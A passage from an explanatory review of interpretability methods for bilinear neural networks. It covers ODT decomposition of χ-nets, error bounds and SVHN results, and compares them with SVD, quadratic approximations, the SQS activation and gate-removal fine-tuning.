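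ODT works on the network's bonds, the internal vectors that one part passes to the next. A three-layer χ-net has four bonds, because the embedding and unembedding count as parts. The coordinates of a bond are arbitrary, since the next part can undo any invertible change to them. ODT uses this freedom to choose coordinates ranked by their importance to the whole network.

Let f₀ be the embedding, f₁ to f_L the bilinear layers and f_{L+1} the unembedding. After symmetrising, we write each bilinear layer as a table with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs.

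1. **Orthogonalise, from the pixels up.** Factor each table as fᵢ = RᵢQᵢ, where the rows of Qᵢ have length one and are at right angles to each other. Keep Qᵢ and move the square matrix Rᵢ into the next layer, which becomes fᵢ₊₁(Rᵢ ⊗ Rᵢ). Rᵢ appears twice because that layer multiplies two copies of its input. The last R goes into the unembedding, where it appears once. The logits don't change.

2. **Diagonalise, from the logits down.** For the last bond, compute G_{L+1} = f_{L+1}ᵀf_{L+1}. For each lower bond, compute

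   Gᵢ(j, k) = Σ Qᵢ(a; j, m) Gᵢ₊₁(a, b) Qᵢ(b; k, m),

   summed over a, b and m. The eigenvectors of Gᵢ are the ranked directions of the bond. An eigenvalue is the squared size of the part of the whole network's tensor that passes through its direction.

3. **Truncate.** Keep the rᵢ strongest eigenvectors at each bond and multiply them into the parts on either side, which makes both parts smaller.

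In code, with the constant input treated as an ordinary coordinate:

```
def split(M):                                # M = R @ Q, rows of Q orthonormal
    q, r = qr(M.T)
    return r.T, q.T

R, Q[0] = split(F[0])                        # embedding
for i in range(1, L + 1):
    C = einsum('ajk,jm,kn->amn', F[i], R, R)
    R, q = split(C.reshape(len(C), -1))
    Q[i] = q.reshape(-1, *C.shape[1:])

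U = U @ R                                    # unembedding
G = U.T @ U
for i in range(L, -1, -1):
    strength[i], V[i] = eigh(G)              # bond above part i
    if i > 0:
        G = einsum('ajm,ab,bkm->jk', Q[i], G, Q[i])
```

After the first step, everything below a bond has orthonormal rows, so multiplying it by its own transpose gives the identity. Only the parts above the bond remain in the calculation, which makes the second step practical to compute.

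For L layers of hidden width h, the running time is O(L·h⁴) and the memory is O(h³). With h = 256, this is a few billion operations per layer and 17 million stored numbers, which a laptop can handle easily. With h = 4,096, one layer's table would take about 275 gigabytes in single precision. Dooms and colleagues also identify memory as the main obstacle for wide models.

### The error bound

Truncation comes with a guarantee. An L-layer network has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 bonds once all the copies in the tree are counted separately, so a three-layer network has 15. If the discarded directions hold at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the total squared strength at each bond, then

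‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖,

where χ and χ′ are the tensors of the full and truncated networks and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For three layers and an error of 10%, each bond can lose no more than 0.01/15, or about 0.07%, of its squared strength.

(Dooms and colleagues print the condition in terms of the squared entries of Gᵢ. Because the eigenvalues of Gᵢ are already squared strengths, this would square them again and make weak directions look negligible. One direction of strength 1 and a hundred of strength 0.1 have equal total squared strength, but after squaring again the hundred make up only 1%.)

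The guarantee applies to the tensor's entries, not to accuracy. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, so the effect on real images has to be measured by experiment.

### Results on house numbers

The main experiment used a three-layer χ-net with a width of 256, trained on greyscale SVHN images. The network classified about 85% of the test images correctly. Removing about 70% of the dimensions with ODT did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. If the cuts are even, removing 90% leaves roughly 26 dimensions per bond.

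The loss changed less smoothly. It dipped after about 90% of the dimensions were removed and then rose sharply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations. Removing only part of the tail might unbalance the correlations that remain, while removing all of it would help.

They also compared ODT with an ordinary SVD of each layer by itself. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each bond.

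| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (after the embedding) | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 (before the unembedding) | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The last row shows most clearly what the local SVD misses. The unembedding produces only ten logits, so at most ten independent directions of bond 3 can affect them. A local SVD of the layer below finds 229 because it does not include the unembedding.

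The same thing can happen more gradually, when a long tail of weak directions looks important in each layer but almost disappears when the layers are combined. Suppose one part of a network writes to 100 directions, one with strength 1 and 99 with strength 0.1, and the next part reads them with the same strengths. By itself, each part has about 60 effective dimensions, measured by (L₁/L₂)². But a signal that passes through a weak direction is weakened twice, to 0.01, so the two parts together have only 3.9 effective dimensions.

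The effective numbers for the first two bonds, 2.1 and 3.3, are low because the constant input dominates those bonds, so they don't mean that the model uses only two or three patterns in an image. Without the constant input, Dooms and colleagues get about 14 for every layer, presumably excluding bond 3, where the maximum is ten. They take 14 to be the intrinsic dimensionality of the dataset. It is still far below 83, but the reduction is smaller than it appears in the table.

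The accuracy result also needs a comparison, because many trained networks have spare capacity and a model that stays accurate after losing 70% of its dimensions is not necessarily unusual. Dooms and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model truncated to the same size by local SVD, or of a χ-net of that size trained from scratch. These comparisons would show how much of the benefit comes from ODT.

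### Tracing digits back to pixels

The constant also explains how a three-layer network can have readable pictures. When a layer multiplies a dimension by the constant 1, the result is linear in that dimension. Dooms and colleagues found that such products make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers. These layers therefore mostly add patterns instead of multiplying them, and nearly all the essential multiplication happens in the last layer.

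This permits a shortcut. Take an eigenvector v of the last layer for some digit, ignore the quadratic parts of the first two layers, and call their linear parts A₁ and A₂. The corresponding picture is

EᵀA₁ᵀA₂ᵀv.

Each eigenvector has one picture, as in a single-layer model, and there is no tree. The strongest positive picture often resembled a typical digit, and the second showed its most noticeable stroke. The negative pictures tended to show strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as a stroke closing the top of a 5, which would make it look like a 9.

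The dataset may partly explain why the lower layers are so simple. It mixes light-on-dark and dark-on-light numbers, and a single square can handle both because squaring the overlap removes its sign. Extra multiplications may therefore have had little to add.

How much the pictures leave out is less certain, because a share of the norm measures only the weights, and the effect of a quadratic term also depends on the size of its input. For example, a layer that outputs 4.24h + h² has the symmetric matrix [[0, 2.12], [2.12, 1]], in which the constant interactions account for 90% of the squared norm. The linear term is more than eight times as large as the quadratic term when h is 0.5, but the two are equal when h is 4.24.

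Deleting the quadratic parts of the first two layers and measuring accuracy again would show how much of the model's behavior the traced pictures explain. The remaining network would be equivalent to a single bilinear layer with biases, and the pictures would be its exact eigenvectors, apart from the extra entry for the constant. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the pictures would explain nearly everything the model does, while a large drop would mean that the model depends on interactions they leave out. Dooms and colleagues do not report this test.

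### When the lower layers do multiply

The tracing shortcut would fail in a network whose first layers actually multiply features together. For example, the first layer might detect a corner by multiplying the responses to a horizontal and a vertical stroke. This product has no linear part, so the traced picture would be blank even if the corner were the most important feature of a class. If the layer combined linear terms with products, the picture would be more misleading, because it would show only the linear part with no sign that anything was missing.

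ODT's ranking and error bound hold for any network of this form, whether or not the lower layers are nearly linear. If they were not, however, a highly ranked direction would be a polynomial of degree 2 or 4 in the pixels, and no single image could represent it.

The two methods could be combined. After truncation to 26 dimensions per bond, each layer has 26 interaction matrices, one for each retained direction, and each matrix has 26 rows and columns. All ten digits share these matrices, which replace millions of separate branches. Someone could decompose each matrix and follow the strong entries downwards. The first two layers of the SVHN model had very sparse matrices, which would make this practical, but the last layer's matrices were denser. Without sparsity, the 26 matrices in each layer would still contain thousands of interactions between pairs of abstract quantities. Dooms and colleagues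 also expect deeper models to contain complicated interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

So the evidence that deep models are readable comes from a case where depth was hardly needed. A better test would be a task that can be solved with several bilinear layers but not with one, such as recognising whether a stroke forms a closed loop.

### The cost in accuracy

Dooms and colleagues trained χ-nets and ReLU networks of four depths on SVHN with the same settings.

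| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

Dooms and colleagues describe χ-nets and ReLU networks as equally accurate in their abstract, but their table shows that the ReLU networks are consistently more accurate. The test set has about 26,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points, and random variation in the test images cannot explain the gap. A four-layer χ-net is about as accurate as a two-layer ReLU network. Both were trained for 20 epochs, and the gap could widen with more training, because Dooms and colleagues observe that longer training sometimes helps ReLU networks but not χ-nets.

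The χ-net gains only 1.6 points from going from one layer to three. This agrees with the finding that its first two layers are nearly linear, since a linear layer adds no expressive power.

The drop in performance appears to be small in language models, where data is plentiful. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with 500 million parameters and found that the version built from multiplications needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Because of caveats about the set-up, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

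### Later work

The same researchers have since moved from deep image classifiers to other subjects, including language-model activations in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Gauderis and colleagues developed a theory for judging decompositions by the number of bits needed to describe their parts and connections. In their worked example, a linear classifier of animals and colours takes 2,096 bits as one dense matrix and 1,744 bits once the two tasks have separate paths. One could in principle use the theory to compare a tree of eigenvectors with a truncated χ-net, but Gauderis and colleagues cite the χ-net results only as an early sign that such measures can scale.

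Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reuse the layer-by-layer calculation behind ODT to compute tensor similarity for deep models. Their deepest example is a language model made of two attention layers, which combine information from different words. They compared 101 checkpoints from its training and found sharp transitions that other measures showed less clearly, but they did not break the model down into interpretable parts.

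## Applying the approach to networks that are not bilinear

Most image classifiers apply ReLU or a similar function between their linear maps, so no fixed matrix of pixel pairs gives their logits. Researchers can still decompose the linear parts, but this gives an incomplete account of the network. They can also approximate the network with a quadratic formula or modify it to be bilinear.

### What an activation function takes away

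The singular value decomposition of a ReLU layer's weight matrix W gives

Wx = σ₁a₁(b₁·x) + σ₂a₂(b₂·x) + …

In a first layer, each b is an image-shaped direction, and the terms add up exactly. The difficulty is that ReLU then acts on their sum, and the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs.

Suppose W = [[2, 1], [2, −1]] and the logit is the sum of the two hidden units after ReLU. The singular values are about 2.83 and 1.41, and the directions b₁ and b₂ are the first and second pixel.

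| Image | Units before ReLU | Logit | Logits of the two pixels shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 + 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3, 1 | 4 | 4 + 1 |
| (1, 3) | 5, −1 | 5 | 4 + 3 |

The second pixel adds 1 to the logit when it is lit alone and nothing when the first pixel is equally bright, so no single number describes its contribution. In a bilinear classifier, an eigenvector's term λ(v·x)² depends only on the image's overlap with that eigenvector.

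The SVD of W also does not take the output weights into account. If the logit were the first unit minus the second, the image (1, 0) would have a logit of zero, although it matches the strongest direction exactly. The sign of each direction in the SVD is also arbitrary. This does not matter in a bilinear layer, where an eigenvector and its negative contribute the same square, but here b₁ gives a logit of 4 and −b₁ gives 0.

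### Singular vectors of filters and word directions

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, applied the idea to convolutional image classifiers. They flattened each of a layer's sliding filters into one row of a matrix, so that the singular vectors have the shape of an image patch. For the first layer of VGG-16, a well-known photo classifier, this gives 27 singular values, compared with about 151,000 when the whole sliding operation is written as one matrix.

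Their small MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. To connect singular vectors with digits, they ran 50 images of each digit through the network and averaged each vector's response over all positions. They called a vector significant for a digit if the average exceeded a threshold on at least 75% of that digit's images. In the second convolutional layer, ten vectors were significant for at least one digit, and some were significant for all ten digits. One responded most to black areas just to the left of a white stroke. In the first fully connected layer, the two strongest vectors corresponded to recognisable shapes, an S-curve and a figure eight.

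These descriptions depend on images throughout, including artificial ones that Praggastis and colleagues optimised to excite a chosen vector. They left pruning the network by its singular vectors to future work, so it is unclear how much the classifier relies on the vectors they described. They cite a result by Dittmer, King and Maass that ReLU dampens signals along weak singular directions, which is a reason to expect strong directions to matter more. They also cite Bau and colleagues, who found that directions close to individual neurons were more meaningful than random rotations of them. This is evidence against using singular vectors as the basis. The finding makes sense because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and the SVD does not take that into account.

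Transformers allow a similar analysis with words in place of pixels. In 2022 work cited by *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Millidge and Black decomposed weight matrices of the language model GPT-2 medium and listed the words closest to each singular vector. They judged about 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers to be interpretable, whereas random matrices gave no meaningful clusters. The method works at any depth because all layers read from and write to one shared space, which the unembedding maps to words. A deep convolutional classifier has no such space, so only its first layer has singular vectors that are pictures.

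### When singular vectors match features

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that decide how much one token (a piece of text, or a patch of an image in a vision transformer) draws on another. They contain an exact bilinear form even in ordinary networks. A head scores a pair of tokens r and s as

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ(uₖ·r)(vₖ·s),

where Ω is the product of two weight matrices and the right-hand side is its SVD. Ω has no redundant antisymmetric part, because r and s are generally different tokens, so SVD is the natural choice here. The terms add up exactly to the score, and only then does a softmax turn the scores into attention.

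Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked when the vectors u and v match the features that the head detects. They trained a toy model that represented 20 known features in ten dimensions. Its head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in r and another was in s. After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger model with 100 features and 20 such pairs, all 20 pairs matched singular vectors.

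They also proved a condition. For a head that looks for a single pair, the singular vector u is proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁,

where x₁ is the feature it looks for in r and the columns of X are all the features that can occur there. If the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and u matches x₁ exactly. Otherwise it is tilted. With the two overlapping templates a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6) as the only features, a head that looks for a has u in the direction of the adversarial mask for a, whose cosine similarity with a is only 0.6. Multiplying u by XXᵀ recovers the feature, but that requires knowing the features or estimating XXᵀ from data.

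The match can hold even when the features are quite uneven. When Franco and colleagues fixed the features and made them nearly as uneven as their estimate for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. In the toy model, training also moved the features that the head detected until they were at right angles to the rest. Training a classifier's first layer can't move its input features in this way, because handwriting determines how strokes overlap in pixel space. The result is therefore less encouraging for strokes in images than for directions deep inside a network.

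Real language models do not come with a list of features, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for the score of the attended token relative to the others. In heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to one language task, one to four terms were typically enough by the end of training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the effect, which is a good control. But terms count as enough once they reach the total, so a large positive term can pass the test even if several negative ones cancel much of it.

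Some of the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values. An analysis of only the largest singular values, which is what most studies of digit classifiers do, would have missed them.

### Fitting a quadratic to a finished network

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and decompose its closest quadratic approximation. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* derives this approximation for networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian.

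A single ReLU unit shows why this can work. If its input z is a standard Gaussian variable, the quadratic with the smallest average squared error is approximately

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z².

It explains 97% of the variance of the unit's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. The error never exceeds 0.2 for z between −2 and 2, but at z = −4 the formula gives 1.4 instead of 0. For a layer without biases and with standard Gaussian pixels, adding up the units gives each class the symmetric matrix

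Q ≈ 0.2 Σₖ pₖwₖwₖᵀ/|wₖ|

along with a linear template, 0.5 Σₖ pₖwₖ. The eigenvectors of this Q are the pictures to inspect.

MNIST digits do not follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so Belrose and Rigg modelled each digit class as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance. The exact solution was then impractical to compute because it involves a table of about 95 billion entries, so they started from the standard Gaussian solution and improved it by gradient descent on samples from these Gaussians. The resulting quadratics explained more than 95% of the variance in the trained network's outputs. Their test of removing directions from the images, described earlier, supports the linear approximation in particular, because the network's accuracy fell in step with that of its approximations.

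The 5% of variance that the best quadratic misses matters for an audit, because a ReLU unit with a large negative bias could output zero on nearly all Gaussian inputs and activate only on a planted trigger. Such a unit would barely affect the best quadratic, whereas the class matrix of a bilinear classifier contains every product that affects the logit. The variance figure also comes from artificial digits. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the highest practical degree for wide networks, so their method alone offers little help if the best quadratic fits a network poorly.

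### An activation function that stays close to bilinear

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* modifies the layer instead. It keeps the product of two linear maps but passes one of them through a function called Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS):

(Wx) ⊙ s(Vx), with s(z) = (z − c·sgn z)/(1 + a|z|).

Here sgn z is the sign of z, and the settings are a = 0.5 and c = 0.01. For small inputs, s(z) is close to z, so the layer is nearly bilinear. For large inputs, s(z) levels off at 2 or −2, which stops the product from growing quadratically.

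| z | s(z) | s(z) as a share of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.67 | 17% |

(The constant c causes a small jump at zero and reverses the sign of inputs smaller than 0.01. The quadratic function from which the paper derives SQS would give +2c in place of −c, so the minus sign may be an error.)

The class matrix comes from W, V and P as if s were absent. Its eigendecomposition is exact as a statement about that matrix, but xᵀQx is no longer the logit. The logit is

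Σₖ pₖ(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x)·g(vₖ·x), where g(z) = s(z)/z,

so each hidden unit's matrix has a weight that changes with the image. The two templates of a unit are no longer interchangeable either. With w·x = 1 and v·x = 4, the unit outputs 1.33, but swapping the templates gives 2.64. Q is the same in both cases. One exact property does survive in a layer without biases: replacing x with −x leaves the logits unchanged, because s changes sign with its input.

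On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the strongest eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear model, and the weaker ones had a similarity of at least 0.5. The similarity for the strongest eigenvectors is higher than the 0.8 to 0.9 that Pearce and colleagues found between separately trained bilinear models. Heavier input noise or shared starting weights could explain the difference.

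SQS also recovered most of the accuracy that bilinear layers lose on clothing.

| Layer | MNIST accuracy | MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 97.8% | 0.143 | 84.6% | 0.567 |
| SQS | 97.9% | 0.083 | 86.2% | 0.389 |
| SwiGLU | 97.8% | 0.073 | 86.8% | 0.361 |
| GELU | 97.9% | 0.068 | 86.8% | 0.360 |

The paper states at one point that SQS reached the lowest loss, but its table gives lower losses for SwiGLU and GELU. The accuracies also come from two-layer networks and the eigenvectors from one-layer networks, so the paper does not show both benefits in a single model.

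The similarity of the pictures does not show that they explain the SQS network's decisions. For that, one has to compare the quadratic formula with the network on real images:

```
A, B = W @ E, V @ E                  # templates in pixel space
z1, z2 = X @ A.T, X @ B.T
actual = (z1 * s(z2)) @ P.T          # the network's logits
quad   = (z1 * z2) @ P.T             # what the eigenvectors add up to
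print((actual.argmax(1) == quad.argmax(1)).mean())
```

The result is the share of images on which both choose the same class, which the paper does not report. The eigenvectors would be a good guide to most decisions if that share were 99%, but at 85% many decisions would depend on the shrinking, which the eigenvectors leave out.

### Removing the gate by fine-tuning

SwiGLU passes one of its two linear maps through the function z·sigmoid(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model for another 280 million.

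The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra training with its gate intact, which corresponds to a perplexity about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and Pearce and colleagues had tried only one schedule, so the conversion could probably be done with a smaller increase in loss. The extra training was only about 0.013% of the original amount.

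An image classifier with gated layers could go through the same procedure, although Pearce and colleagues tried it only on a language model. The procedure would not work on a plain ReLU network. ReLU is the limit of z·sigmoid(βz) as β grows, but a ReLU layer has only one linear map, so lowering β to zero would make the layer linear and leave no products to decompose.

Conversion also produces a new network, which may differ from the original on particular inputs even if its loss is similar. An auditor would have to measure how often the converted classifier agrees with the original, especially on unusual images. Conversion leaves TinyLlama's softmax attention unchanged, so the exact formula describes each converted layer but not the whole model.

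### The cost of training bilinear models from the start

A bilinear model trained from scratch has no original network to match, so it only needs to be compared with a ReLU model on performance. On images of house numbers, it did worse by about two percentage points. Larger comparisons have used language models.

Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The table gives the models' losses. ReGLU is a gated layer with ReLU as its gate.

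| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer epochs to match the bilinear model's final loss, but each epoch took longer, so the advantage disappeared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues note that faster code could change this. The bilinear model's disadvantage is therefore mainly that it needs more data, which should matter more for an image dataset of fixed size than for web text.

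In Riggs's comparison of models with 500 million parameters, replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. The 4% of extra data was needed to make up for also replacing softmax attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, even though this version had about 10% more parameters. In smaller models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, the versions built from products did much worse. Riggs suspects that the cause was the training settings, which other people had tuned for softmax attention at that size.

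Only the first of these changes is relevant to image classifiers like those trained on MNIST, since they have no attention. The language results are not a reason to dismiss the gap on SVHN, where the networks were small and the number of images was fixed.

### The objection that deployed models are not bilinear

A method that needs a special architecture cannot explain the classifiers and language models that people already use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since most state-of-the-art models are not polynomial networks. They acknowledge that the limitation would be most serious if polynomial networks performed worse, because nobody would then have a reason to adopt them.

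They reply that polynomial networks seem able to compete with standard ones and would be useful as test beds even if they could not. Riggs goes further and advises anyone interpreting language models with fewer than a billion parameters to use these architectures. Researchers study models of that size to learn from them, so they can choose the design. The bilinear layer also differs by only one function from SwiGLU, which DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 use. Riggs argues that researchers who cannot explain how a network performs a task when every tool of linear algebra applies are unlikely to do so when those tools fail. Riggs admits that the easier case is still very hard and that no one has yet interpreted a bilinear transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2.

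This is a good reason to develop and test methods on bilinear models, but a weaker reason to believe that the findings hold for other networks. For example, the bilinear classifier stored the secret MNIST rule in one eigenvector, while the convolutional network spread it over 79 neurons. Although both networks followed nearly the same rule, a description of the bilinear classifier's mechanism would have been wrong for the convolutional network.

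Photographs are a further obstacle, because an eigenvector over all pixels ties a pattern to one position. A bilinear convolutional layer would avoid this by using one symmetric matrix per output channel, covering a small patch. For 3×3 patches of a colour image, each matrix would have only 27 rows. But stacking such layers brings back the problem of rising degree. Making all 15 of VGG-16's hidden ReLU layers bilinear would produce a polynomial of degree up to 32,768. Its pooling steps, which keep the largest value in each small region, would also have to be replaced, because taking a maximum is not a polynomial operation. Averaging over each region instead would keep the formula exact.
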